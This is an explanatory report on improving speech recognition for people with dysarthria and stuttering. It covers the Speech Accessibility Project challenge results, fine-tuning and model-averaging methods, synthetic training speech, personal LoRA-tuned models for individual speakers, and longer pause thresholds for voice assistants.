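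Twenty-two teams submitted working systems, and 12 of them had a lower WER than Whisper large-v2, the best off-the-shelf recogniser the organisers had tried. On the final test, large-v2 had a WER of 17.82 per cent. The winning team, from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan (Speech Accessibility Project, 2025), had 8.11 per cent, and the next four teams had between 10 and 12 per cent. The newer Whisper large-v3 did worse than large-v2, with a WER of 22.81 per cent, so a later version of a product is not always better for these speakers.

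The winner's error rate varied widely between people. Its mean WER was 5.1 per cent for speakers with ALS, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and 9.6 per cent for speakers with Parkinson's disease, with a standard deviation of 14.0 points. Since a WER can't fall below zero, a spread as wide as the one for Parkinson's means most of those speakers had error rates below the mean and a few had rates far above it. The test included too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke for Zheng and colleagues to report separate results.

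### What the winners did

The Toyohashi team started from Parakeet, a public recogniser from the chip company NVIDIA, and fine-tuned it on the SAP recordings. In fine-tuning, the software computes the probability the model assigns to the correct transcript of each recording, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise that probability. Training on pooled recordings produces one model for everybody instead of a personal model for each speaker. Many researchers had started from networks trained on unlabelled audio. In *Fine-tuning Parakeet-TDT for Dysarthric Speech Recognition in the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, Takahashi, Hojo and colleagues (2025) expected better results from a model that was already an accurate recogniser, and their win supports that choice.

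A small amount of training speech produces much of the gain. Ducorroy and Riad (2025), in *Robust fine-tuning of speech recognition models via model merging*, fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on different amounts of SAP speech. The table gives the WER (%) for speakers not in the training data. The last column gives the best result from averaging several fine-tuned models, a technique explained below.

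| Training speech | One fine-tuned model | Several models averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | – |
| 1 hour | 21.2 | 19.0 |
| 10 hours | 18.5 | 17.1 |
| 289 hours | 15.0 | 13.4 |

Training one model on a single hour of SAP speech produced two-thirds of the improvement it gained from all 289 hours. The researchers drew that hour at random from the training set, so it probably included many speakers. Some of the early gain may have come from learning SAP's transcription conventions rather than from getting better at recognizing slurred speech.

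These error rates are high because Ducorroy and Riad chose to include every development recording longer than 30 seconds. Another team measured a WER of only 12.3 per cent for the same untrained version of Whisper on SAP's development speakers. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor guide to which system is better, even when the papers use the same collection.

Long recordings were a major source of error. After ordinary fine-tuning, Ducorroy and Riad's model had a WER of 8.3 per cent on recordings of up to 5 seconds, 13.1 per cent on those of 5 to 30 seconds and 30.8 per cent on longer ones. Whisper accepts only 30 seconds of audio at a time, so they had left longer recordings out of training.

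The Toyohashi team cut long recordings into sentences instead. They used forced alignment, which takes a known transcript and finds when each word occurs in the audio, so each piece keeps the right text. This lets a team train on speech it would otherwise discard. The runner-up cut recordings into pieces of about 15 seconds, using a detector that finds where speech starts and stops. Cutting should help dictation and conversation more than commands to an assistant, because most commands last only a few seconds.

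The winners' last main step was to average the parameters of several versions of the model:

θ_average = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

Each θ is the full list of one fine-tuned model's parameters, and the lists are averaged position by position. This works because every version started from the same trained recogniser and stayed close to it. Averaging unrelated networks would produce nonsense, because the same position would have a different function in each. A common explanation is that the fine-tuned versions lie in the same broad region of good parameter settings, and that averaging cancels some of the accidental differences between them. The user's device still runs a single model, so there is no extra delay.

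Ducorroy and Riad tested the technique with 30 fine-tuned versions of Whisper, each trained with different settings. Averaging lowered the WER from 15.0 to 13.2 per cent overall, and from 30.8 to 25.8 per cent on recordings longer than 30 seconds. It helped even to add versions that were worse than average on their own. On the challenge's first hidden test, the WER fell from 14.5 per cent for one fine-tuned model to 10.8 per cent for the best average, so the gain extended beyond the speakers used to choose the models. With Turbo, a smaller, faster version of Whisper, averaging lowered the WER by only half a percentage point.

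Other teams asked a language model to correct the recogniser's transcripts, or gave the recogniser a summary of each speaker's voice.

### The 2026 challenge

The speakers in the second challenge are much more varied. Its training set has 875 people, 311 of them with Parkinson's disease. Of the 193 people in the two hidden tests combined, 66 have ALS, 58 have cerebral palsy, 32 have Down syndrome, 24 have had a stroke and only 13 have Parkinson's disease. Scores from the two years are therefore not comparable.

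Character error rate replaced word error rate as the main measure because, according to the Speech Accessibility Project, it agrees better with human judgements and is more sensitive to differences in pronunciation. A separate track is for systems that transcribe while the person is still talking. For these, the organisers measure the median time from the start of speech to the first text and from the end of the audio to the final text. They will divide $10,000 among the systems that no rival beats on both speed and accuracy, including one system that does not work live.

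NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the challenge as one of 16 in its 2026 competition track, according to the Speech Accessibility Project. The second hidden test will decide the winners, but the organisers had not released its results when one team wrote up its entry, in October 2026 or later. The scores below come from the first hidden test, and teams could see those results while they were still improving their systems.

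| System | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Official baseline | 15.26% | 21.53% |
| Small Parakeet model, off the shelf | – | 17.45% |
| Muller and colleagues | 9.91% | 14.03% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 7.81% | 11.69% |

*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes the entry with the lowest error rate in the table. The entry made about half as many character errors as the official baseline, but the baseline was not the best recogniser available. The entry's WER was a third lower than that of the small Parakeet model, which had not been trained on atypical speech.

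The figure for that Parakeet model comes from dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*, the page for a public recogniser fine-tuned on the challenge data. The page also describes a training mistake. SAP's transcripts include the question shown to the speaker, in square brackets, although nobody reads it aloud. The developer left those questions in the training data, so the recogniser learned to output questions that were not in the audio. Its WER on the development set was a misleadingly low 13.46 per cent, because the transcripts used for scoring contained the same questions. On the hidden test its WER was 32.08 per cent, nearly twice that of the model before fine-tuning. The developer then removed the questions and retrained the recogniser.

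### Who gains from fine-tuning

Nguyen and colleagues used much the same method as the 2025 winners. They fine-tuned the large version of Parakeet on about 950 hours of SAP speech from more than 1,100 people, then averaged several fine-tuned models. They used no synthetic speech. To compare conditions, they tested a nearly identical model on 41 development-set speakers who were not in its training data. The table gives the CER in per cent.

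| Condition | Speakers | Fine-tuned | Parakeet before fine-tuning | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| ALS | 10 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 8.5 | 20.4 | 19.6 |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 7.0 | 14.7 | 15.1 |
| Stroke | 4 | 8.6 | 20.6 | 20.8 |
| All | 41 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 12.7 |

Fine-tuning reduced errors in every group and narrowed the gaps between them, but the figures for individual groups are uncertain. For the four people with stroke, the confidence interval after fine-tuning runs from 3 to 17 per cent. The same model's CER on the hidden test was 7.87 per cent, about 1.3 times its CER on these 41 people. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the hidden test's different mix of conditions could explain part of that increase, and suggest that small groups tend to include few of the speakers who are hardest to recognise.

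Nguyen and colleagues also grouped all 124 development speakers by severity. CANDOR lists severity labels for only 188 of its 1,236 SAP speakers, so they used each person's CER with Whisper as a substitute, then measured how much fine-tuning improved Parakeet. Some people land in the worst group partly because a recogniser happened to do badly on their recordings, and the same recogniser would tend to improve on them by chance alone. Using a second recogniser avoids counting that improvement as a gain from fine-tuning. The table covers only sentences that were not in the training data, and its results come from a single fine-tuned model, not the averaged entry.

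| CER with Whisper | Speakers | Parakeet before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5 to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15 to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The people with the most errors improved most, both in percentage points and in proportion. The system still got nearly one character in three wrong for them, and dictated text with that many errors would often be unreadable. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people could use the system in practice.

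The WER of the fine-tuned public model from dys-asr varied widely across the same 124 people, from 1.2 to 71.5 per cent. It was below 10 per cent for 65 of them and above 30 per cent for 12. The mean was 7.5 per cent for people with Parkinson's disease and about 20 per cent or slightly more for those with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome.

This kind of accuracy is now possible without a long wait or a specialised processor. Nguyen and colleagues also entered the live track, with systems that ran on ordinary processors and had a CER of about 8 per cent. Their first live entry took more than seven seconds to show a stable first word. Their most accurate live entry showed the first word after a median of 0.41 seconds and the final text 0.52 seconds after the person stopped speaking. They report the sum, about 0.9 seconds, but a user waiting for a light to go off would notice the half-second at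 the end. An assistant would need more time to detect that the speaker had finished and work out what they wanted.

Nguyen and colleagues tried many other changes, but most brought no consistent benefit. Several made no difference on average but worsened recognition for slow or severely affected speakers. A developer who looked only at the average could adopt such a change without noticing the harm.

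### Familiar sentences

SAP asks many participants to read the same commands and sentences, so a test can contain new speakers reading text that also appears in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect by withholding some recordings of 300 training speakers and comparing the CER on these with the CER on recordings of the 124 new speakers. The table gives the results in per cent.

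| Speaker | Sentence | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | Same person said it in training | 12.9 | 0.75 |
| In training | Only other people said it in training | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| In training | New | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| New | In training | 16.2 | 2.6 |
| New | New | 9.9 | 6.4 |

For new speakers, the CER after fine-tuning was 2.58 per cent on familiar sentences and 6.42 per cent on new ones. Before fine-tuning, Parakeet had done worse on the familiar sentences, probably because many were short commands with little context. Fine-tuning removed 84 per cent of the errors on familiar sentences but only 35 per cent on new ones.

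The recogniser has in effect learned which sentences are likely. If the training data contain "lower the temperature three degrees" many times, the recogniser may need only a few recognisable sounds to select that sentence, even when most of the consonants are unclear. A test with equal amounts of familiar and new text would give a CER of about 4.5 per cent, but the CER for a person dictating a new message would be 6.4 per cent.

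The effect of familiarity is probably smaller than the raw difference, because the two sets of recordings also differed in other ways. When Nguyen and colleagues compared recordings of similar length, the CER was 4.89 per cent on familiar sentences and 8.32 per cent on new ones. This gap is still large, and it was larger than the gap between familiar and new speakers.

The 2025 organisers avoided the problem by removing shared sentences from the test, but many other results don't have this protection. More than three-quarters of the 47,929 development recordings in the second challenge were of sentences in the training data for Nguyen and colleagues' model, and dys-asr's overall WER of 11.51 per cent was measured on the same development recordings. The clinic studies described earlier had a similar weakness, because a recogniser may have learned the Rainbow Passage.

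Some of this advantage carries over to a voice assistant, because people give the same few commands every day and a developer can collect those commands from many atypical speakers. The familiar-sentence score is a reasonable guide to how well the assistant will recognise "turn off the light", but not a friend's name or a shopping list. The very low CER on sentences that the same person had already recorded suggests that a user's own recordings could help, although the test and training recordings came from the same sessions.

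### Synthetic and altered speech

Recording hundreds of sentences is tiring for someone with dysarthria, so researchers also try to make more training data from existing recordings. The simplest methods alter these, for example by changing their speed or pitch. SpecAugment, a widely used method, hides random blocks of the spectrogram (a picture of how the sound's frequencies change over time), so the recogniser has to rely on the rest.

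Its benefit on atypical speech is inconsistent. Wagner, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts*, tried it with several ways of fine-tuning Whisper on SAP data. It lowered the WER on development speakers from 11.8 to 10.6 per cent when they retrained the whole model, but raised the WER from 10.9 to 13.3 per cent with one method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

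The same team also generated new recordings. They fine-tuned a speech synthesiser, Parler-TTS, on SAP recordings to imitate dysarthric speech. A language model wrote new sentences in the style of SAP's, and the synthesiser spoke them in varied voices. The table shows the WER on development speakers as the team added more synthetic speech, with the amount given as a share of the real training data. OpenVoice is a second synthesiser, which copied voices from short samples without being fine-tuned.

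| Synthetic speech added | Parler-TTS | OpenVoice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05% | 8.05% |
| 10% | 7.71% | 8.24% |
| 50% | 7.57% | 8.35% |
| 100% | 7.47% | 9.14% |

Synthetic speech from Parler-TTS helped slightly, but speech from the other synthesiser made recognition worse, especially when more of it was used. Speakers with ALS gained most from Parler-TTS, with their WER falling from 6.5 to 4.9 per cent, while for speakers with Down syndrome it fell only from 23.0 to 22.1 per cent. One reason may be that, to remove faulty recordings, the team discarded any synthetic utterance on which a version of Whisper had a WER of 35 per cent or more. This would also have removed convincing imitations of severe dysarthria.

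Some of the benefit may have come from the new sentences rather than the imitated voices. When the synthesiser spoke sentences already in the training data, the WER at 100 per cent was 8.43, slightly worse than with no synthetic speech. This fits the finding that fine-tuned recognisers rely heavily on familiar text.

The competition ended before Wagner and colleagues could score their best models on the hidden test. They did score three models trained with synthetic speech, and each did worse than the corresponding model trained without it. The two that used Parler-TTS had a WER of 11.7 per cent, compared with 11.4 per cent without synthetic speech. A half-point improvement on development speakers may therefore not carry over to other people.

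Testing on synthetic speech is far more misleading than training on it. The Mandarin recogniser with a CER of 33.7 per cent on real dysarthric speech had one of only 4.7 per cent on synthetic speech. Muller and colleagues made the synthetic test recordings from healthy speakers' voices, using the same process that produced much of the training data. The training stage that added synthetic speech lowered the CER on synthetic recordings by 3.3 points but made no detectable difference on real ones.

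A fair test needs real recordings of sentences that the synthesiser has not spoken. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) cloned TORGO speakers' voices from a few seconds of audio, trained Whisper on the cloned speech, and tested it on real recordings of different sentences. It also tested the trained model on SAP speakers to see whether it worked beyond TORGO.

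### Effects on typical speech

Fine-tuning can make a recogniser worse at what it did before, because the new training changes parameters that its earlier performance depended on. If only one person in a household has dysarthria, an assistant that gets better at recognising their speech could fail more often for everyone else.

None of the challenge papers described here reports error rates on typical speakers before and after fine-tuning. The nearest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues' mildest group, whose speech Whisper already transcribed with a CER below 5 per cent. After fine-tuning, their CER on new sentences fell from 2.4 to 1.9 per cent, so there is no sign that it harmed recognition of near-typical speech. But these people recorded the same kind of material as the training speakers, and the result could be different for a healthy person who has a strong regional accent or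 is speaking in a noisy kitchen. The custom recogniser that Hidalgo Lopez and colleagues trained on dysphonic voices also remained accurate on normal ones, though on a narrow range of material.

Developers can limit the risk by mixing typical speech into the training data. They can also leave the original recogniser unchanged and train a small add-on, as Wagner and colleagues did in their most accurate systems. An assistant could then switch off the add-on for users who don't need it, if it can tell who is speaking.

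## Models trained for one speaker

Even after pooled training, recognisers in the 2026 challenge got nearly one character in three wrong for the most severely affected speakers. A personal model may do better for them because it has to fit only one person's way of producing each sound. In a 2019 study by Google researchers, personal models for people with ALS reached a word error rate of about 10 per cent for mild dysarthria and 20 per cent for more severe cases (cited in Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026, *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*). In 2021, Green and colleagues of Project Euphonia found that personal models sometimes outperformed human listeners on short phrases (cited in Condado and Lobo, 2026, *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*).

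### Building a personal model

Condado, a researcher in Portugal, has cerebral palsy and dysarthria. He built his own recogniser with Lobo, a long-standing colleague, on a Mac Studio desktop computer.

He began by writing sentences in Portuguese and reading them into a webcam's microphone in his office. Over a few weeks in August and September 2026, he made 765 recordings, which averaged 16 seconds and totaled 3 hours 22 minutes. The sentences he had written served as the transcripts.

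A transcript must match what the person said, or the model may learn to add words, as happened with the unread questions in the 2026 challenge data. Google's *Help center* for Project Relate, an app that builds personal models, therefore asks users to say every word as written or skip the phrase.

Condado and Lobo used 85 per cent of the recordings for training and the rest for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. For the final test, Lobo wrote 100 new sentences without having seen the training sentences, and Condado recorded them on a different day. Testing on recordings from the same day as the training data can overstate a model's accuracy, because the model may have learned that day's background noise or the speaker's tiredness.

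The next choice is which of the model's weights (its parameters) to change. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, and encoder-only tuning changes just the part that processes the sound. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Condado and Lobo used, leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two small matrices to some of the large ones:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

W is an original matrix with d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The rank r is small, and α controls the strength of the addition. In Whisper large-v3, d is 1,280, so W has about 1.6 million weights. With a rank of 8, A and B together have about 20,000. Condado and Lobo added a pair of these small matrices to each of two matrices in every attention layer. By a rough count, that means training 4 million weights, compared with 1.55 billion in the full model. Training therefore needs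 much less memory, and a household could keep one shared recogniser plus a small file for each person.

On the 100 test sentences, the WER of Whisper large-v3 fell from 30.4 to 12.4 per cent, which is within the rough usability limit of 10 to 15 per cent. The medium version's WER fell from 49.2 to 17.0 per cent. Condado now uses the model through a phone app that repeats his words in a synthetic voice. The delay after he stops speaking is about 1.85 seconds when both devices are on the same local network. He uses the app for tasks such as ordering coffee, but recognition is noticeably worse in noisy places.

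The last step is to repeat the process as the voice or its uses change. The user corrects transcripts from everyday use, adds them to the training data and fine-tunes the model again.

### Starting from other people's recordings

Pooled training and personal training can also be combined. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (Raja, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) compared the options using the small version of Whisper and the eight TORGO speakers with dysarthria. The table gives the average WER in per cent. Without fine-tuning, it was 70.9.

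| Recordings used for fine-tuning | Whole model | Encoder only | Decoder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's own | 36.6 | 36.5 | 54.2 |
| Other speakers' | 58.2 | 49.3 | 64.4 |
| Other speakers', then the speaker's own | 47.0 | 32.6 | 46.8 |

Changing only the encoder worked best or tied for best in every row. This makes sense for dysarthria, which alters a person's sounds but not their vocabulary or grammar, so the decoder has less to learn. The decoder also seems to get worse when it is retrained twice on so few recordings.

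The lowest word error rate (WER), 32.6 per cent, is too optimistic because it counts only the best of seven models for each speaker. Raja and colleagues trained seven pooled models per speaker, each leaving out a different person, and then personalised all seven. The average WER across the seven was 36.5 per cent, the same as training on the speaker's own recordings alone. A new user would need to make extra recordings to find out which pooled model to start from.

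Pooled training may also reduce how much people need to record. With it, 128 personal recordings gave a WER of 36.43 per cent, compared with 36.99 per cent for 256 recordings without it. But some speakers' tests were very small. One man's published scores are consistent with a test of 28 words, so one more correct word from him would lower the eight-speaker average by over 0.4 points. The evidence that pooled training halves the recording needed is therefore weak, though Raja and colleagues found a larger advantage when people had made fewer recordings. *Two-Stage Adaptation for Non-Normative Speech Recognition* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question for both dysarthria and aphasia.

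Pooled training can also harm recognition of a mildly affected voice. For the man in TORGO with the clearest speech, encoder-only training on other people's recordings raised the WER from 7.1 to 9.8 per cent.

### Three more speakers

Other single-speaker studies from 2026 concern people whose speech off-the-shelf recognisers could hardly transcribe. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) tested Whisper large-v3, Google's Chirp 3 and Omnilingual ASR on a Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria. The average WER was more than 70 per cent. Fine-tuning reduced the errors considerably, but the WER remained above 23 per cent, and spontaneous speech and long read sentences still needed the most improvement. In *Exploring Bilingual Phoneme-Level Contrastive Learning for Personalized Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Meszka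 (2026) describes 7.95 hours of Dutch and 11.70 hours of English recordings that appear to come from the same man, whose dysarthria followed a brain injury.

Huber and colleagues worked with a German speaker whose dysarthria resulted from a rare viral brain disease. The speaker read fairy tales aloud at home for 92 hours.

*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser built for a Czech teenager who is paralysed after a spinal injury. The teenager has severe dysarthria and a tracheostomy, an opening through the neck into the windpipe. The speech is weak, often interrupted and sometimes whispered, at 25 to 30 words a minute. Whisper large-v3 transcribed none of the words correctly.

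The table compares these results with Condado's. The Czech figures are CERs, which are usually lower than WERs for the same transcript.

| Speaker | Own recordings | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 3.4 hours | New sentences | WER 30.4% | WER 12.4% |
| Dutch | About 8 hours | Reading and spontaneous speech | WER above 70% | WER above 23% |
| German | 98.6 hours | Fairy tales | WER 128.4% | WER 9.7% |
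| Czech | 27.4 hours | Scripted conversations | CER 94.4% | CER 43.3% |
| Czech | 27.4 hours | One spontaneous conversation | CER 152.9% | CER 63.7% |

More recordings did not guarantee a better result. The Czech system had eight times as much of its user's speech as Condado's did, but still got almost half the characters wrong in scripted conversations. Severity and the choice of recogniser each explain part of the difference. Nadrchal and colleagues chose Whisper Base, a much smaller model, so that text would appear within about 2.5 seconds. After extra training in Czech, its CER even on typical voices was 19.7 per cent for the same scripts and 25.6 per cent for spontaneous conversations.

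They trained the model first on ordinary Czech, then on ordinary speech altered to resemble the teenager's, and finally on the teenager's own recordings. The alterations replaced vocal-fold vibration with noise, slowed the speech to a quarter of its speed and inserted short silences. Skipping the first two stages made no difference on scripted conversations, but raised the CER on the spontaneous one from 63.7 to 94.9 per cent. A person's own recordings may teach a model that person's sounds but not enough about how people converse.

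The error rate was high, but the teenager told the researchers that "it really understands me... essentially most of the time". Some errors were only homophones or missing accents, which a reader can easily correct.

### Where full tuning and LoRA disagree

Huber and colleagues also tried LoRA at rank 8, the rank Condado and Lobo used. With the same recordings, LoRA's WER was 15 to 39 per cent higher in relative terms than full tuning's. If full tuning gave a WER of 10 per cent, LoRA would give 11.5 to 13.9 per cent. The researchers suspect that LoRA's small matrices could not capture how much this speaker's voice differed from typical speech.

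Condado and Lobo rejected full tuning partly because a large model trained on a few hours of speech can overfit, learning accidental details of the training recordings and doing worse on new ones. They did not test full tuning, so their good result does not show that LoRA was the better choice. In the German study, full tuning consistently did better, including with small amounts of data.

The two speakers also had very different error rates before training. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 30 per cent for Condado and 128 per cent for the German speaker, so a small adjustment may have been enough for Condado. Condado and Lobo also tried ranks from 2 to 16 before choosing 8, whereas Huber and colleagues report only one rank. A higher rank might have closed some of the gap.

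Add-ons can work well when the training data come from many people, as in Wagner and colleagues' study. To find out which method works better for personal models, researchers would need to compare full tuning with LoRA at several ranks, using the same people with mild to severe dysarthria. For now, LoRA is a reasonable first choice on a home computer, and full tuning is worth trying if the result is still poor. The improvement from either method is much larger than the difference between them.

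### Comparison with human listeners

Zhang and colleagues found that human listeners also had an average WER above 70 per cent on the Dutch speaker, so the personal models did much better than people. *Computer outperforms humans in speech recognition*, an article in TU Delft's magazine Delta, describes a science festival demonstration that apparently used the same speaker's recordings. The audience got 35.5 per cent of the words right and the personal model got 86.4 per cent.

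The model was trained on hours of the speaker's voice, while the listeners had little chance to get used to it. Lobo's experience with Condado shows how much practice can help a listener. When Condado was a student in Lobo's class, Lobo could not understand his questions and a classmate had to repeat them, but Lobo now understands him almost perfectly.

Nadrchal and colleagues tested the personal model and two groups of listeners on 25 recordings of one to three words. Eight strangers had an average character error rate (CER) of 118 per cent, four of the teenager's assistants averaged 70.8 per cent, and the model had 56.5 per cent. The best assistant did better than the model, at 42.3 per cent, but had also prepared the recordings, and so knew what the teenager was likely to say and was used to hearing the voice without seeing the face.

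The test is closer to what a smart speaker faces, since it has only the sound. In person, the assistants can also read the teenager's lips and ask questions, so the test does not show that the model recognizes the teenager's speech better than they do. A few isolated words are also hard for anyone to understand, and a longer test might have produced a different ranking.

### How much to record

Recording is hard work for the people who most need a personal model. The Dutch speaker, who travelled to a soundproof studio by train, told Delta that talking is very tiring and that he has to stop to swallow. The German speaker needed long breaks and said collecting the recordings would have been impossible without a tool for recording unsupervised at home.

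For their everyday test, Huber and colleagues used 8.8 hours of speech that the speaker had recorded and corrected while using the app. The table gives the WER in per cent for full tuning.

| Training recordings | Fairy tales | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4 | 109.7 |
| 1.4 hours of reading | 15.8 | 38.0 |
| 22.5 hours of reading | 10.7 | 16.1 |
| 89.8 hours of reading | – | 7.8 |
| 89.8 hours of reading and 8.8 hours of everyday use | 9.7 | – |

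For fairy tales, the first 1.4 hours of recordings produced nearly all the improvement, and the last 76 hours lowered the WER by only one point. For everyday use, increasing the recordings from 22.5 to 89.8 hours halved the WER. Someone who reads a few dozen phrases and tests the model on similar ones could therefore conclude too early that they have recorded enough.

The 7.8 per cent is probably somewhat too low. The speaker made the reference transcripts by editing a personal model's output, so any mistake they overlooked would be scored as correct if a similar model repeated it.

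More varied material might help as much as more hours. The Czech teenager called the reading sessions "a drag", so Nadrchal and colleagues replaced most of them with artificial conversations. A language model wrote dialogues about the teenager's interests, a synthetic voice played one character, and the teenager repeated the other's lines. These sessions averaged 420 words, compared with 230 for reading. Each session yielded about twice as many minutes of speech, though the teenager did not speak faster.

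Typical speech is a poor substitute for recordings of the person's own speech. When Meszka replaced some of the Dutch speaker's recordings with about the same amount of typical speech, recognition became worse. Adding typical speech to his full set of recordings improved recognition, though perhaps only because there was more data. A synthesiser could provide closer imitations of the person's speech. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion* (2025) used recordings from before a person became ill to capture their voice, then adapted the synthesiser to produce dysarthric speech in that voice. This would suit someone who has old recordings of themselves but now tires quickly.

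### Vocabulary

A personal model also learns what its user tends to say. The Czech teenager says the recogniser often fails on the names of rockets and space shuttles. The system strongly favours words from a Czech dictionary and the training sessions. This lowered the average CER from 63.9 to 50.6 per cent, but it may be one reason why the system gets unfamiliar names wrong. Google tells Relate users to record an important name in three to five different phrases.

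As with pooled training, a narrow vocabulary matters less for home control than for dictation. A person who mainly wants to switch lights and play music could record those commands several times, along with the names of rooms and favourite artists. None of the four people's systems runs inside a smart speaker, so it is unclear how much a personal model would improve such a device.

### When the voice changes

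A personal model can go out of date as a disease such as ALS progresses, and Google warns that Relate becomes less useful over time if a person's voice is changing quickly. A model can also go out of date when a person's speech improves. The Dutch speaker told Delta that all the talking had made his speech dramatically better. The 86.4 per cent score applies only to his voice in the older recordings, but the researchers plan to test the model on his current voice.

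Some voice changes are too brief to justify retraining. If Parkinson's medication noticeably affects a person's speech, it would make sense to record both before and after a dose so that one model covers both states. Google advises people who use speech-therapy techniques to use them both when recording and in daily use, or not at all. Updating a personal model during a cold carries the same risk as updating a phone's stored voice samples, unless the older recordings stay in the training data.

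A change of microphone can have a similar effect. The Czech model's CER averaged 65.7 per cent on recordings made through the phone app. After the researchers fine-tuned it on nearly six hours of such recordings, the CER fell to 50.6 per cent. They attribute much of the improvement to the model adapting to the phone's noise suppression, although the additional speech may also have helped.

How often a model needs retraining is still unknown. A user could record the same 20 or 30 sentences every month, keep them out of the training data and check whether the error rate rises. Condado's test recordings came from a different day, but too soon after training to reveal a slow change.

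### Privacy

Recordings of disordered speech can identify a person and reveal a health condition. Condado and Lobo point out that European data-protection law has stricter rules for health data. Their system does training and recognition on Condado's computer, which receives audio from the phone over an encrypted connection. The Dutch model can also run locally. The German speaker's app sends audio to a server because a large model would be slow on a phone.

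People who train a model at home don't have to trust a company with their recordings, but they need technical skill. Condado has programmed since childhood. He and Lobo have published their code and instructions, but they acknowledge that the method has not yet been shown to work for someone without their expertise.

The other people in these studies had help from research teams, and all were willing to spend many hours recording. Someone who gave up after an hour would be unlikely to appear in a published study. The results show that a personal model can work for a severely affected voice, but the success rate cannot be estimated from a study of one person.

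### Products that offer personal models

Google's Project Relate is not accepting new users, though existing users can keep the app. It has been available to English-speaking adults with Android devices in ten countries. Users record 500 phrases, which takes one to two hours, according to 9to5Google's *Google’s Project Relate gets wider Play Store availability, Material You redesign* (2023). The app then rates the new model's recognition of the user's speech as low, medium or high. Google cautions that the app may not work well for people whose closest friends and family cannot understand them.

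When it launched, Relate could send commands directly to Google Assistant or repeat them in a clear synthetic voice for a home device, according to Google's *A communication tool for people with non-standard speech*. The help pages now describe transcribing conversations, repeating phrases and typing by voice.

Project Euphonia has also released an open-source toolkit for recording phrases and fine-tuning a personal model. Condado and Lobo note that the toolkit is aimed at developers and uses Google's cloud services by default.

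Voiceitt, a commercial service, still offers personal models. It can speak the user's words in a computerised voice, take dictation, provide captions in Zoom, Teams and Webex, and enter text in the Chrome browser. Users must make 50 recordings, and Voiceitt suggests making more if recognition is not good enough. Users can also email corrections, which the company adds to their voice profile. Voiceitt says the model is ready within a few hours.

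Fifty phrases are much less to record than Relate's 500 or Condado's 765, but these numbers don't measure accuracy. Someone considering a subscription could record the first 50 phrases, then try 20 new sentences like the ones they use every day and count the errors before deciding whether to record more.

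## Changes to the assistant that need no retraining of the recogniser

A personal model takes hours of recording, and most people cannot install one on a smart speaker. Other parts of an assistant are easier to change. A developer can make the device wait longer before it stops listening, or have the assistant ask a question when the recognition result is uncertain, without changing the recogniser. Phone owners can already change some settings themselves.

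### Before recognition: pauses, buttons and shortcuts

Lea and colleagues surveyed 61 people who stutter. Among the 59 who had used a voice assistant, the most common reasons for not using one more often were being cut off (36 people) and poor recognition (34). One person wrote that a smart speaker treats the slightest pause as the end of a command, which creates "a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse". A short pause limit can therefore cause some of the pauses that get the speaker cut off.

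The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold at which the endpointer decides that the user has finished. Lea and colleagues used recordings from 50 people who stutter to choose three higher thresholds, intended to cut off about 3 per cent of commands from speakers with mild, moderate and severe stutters respectively. They then tested the thresholds on 5,370 recordings from 41 other people, all with moderate or severe stutters. The standard threshold cut off more than half the commands of seven of these people.

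| Threshold chosen for | Commands cut off | Median delay after speech | Delay exceeded by 1 command in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

Moving from the standard threshold to the mild one adds about 1.2 seconds to a typical command and prevents 19 cut-offs per 100 commands. That is roughly 6.5 seconds of extra waiting for each cut-off avoided, and repeating a command probably takes at least as long, as well as more effort. The extra waiting per cut-off avoided rises to about 22 seconds when going from mild to moderate and about 54 from moderate to severe, so the longest wait makes sense mainly for someone with long blocks. An assistant could also adapt, for instance by raising the threshold for a user who often restarts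 a command right after a cut-off, but Lea and colleagues tested only fixed thresholds.

Siri users can choose between three pause times (Default, Longer and Longest) in the iPhone's accessibility settings. According to MacRumors' *How to Make Siri Listen to You for Longer*, the longer settings also give people more time to start speaking. Amazon's Echo has a similar option, but in the month-long home study Alexa still missed parts of some requests when it was turned on.

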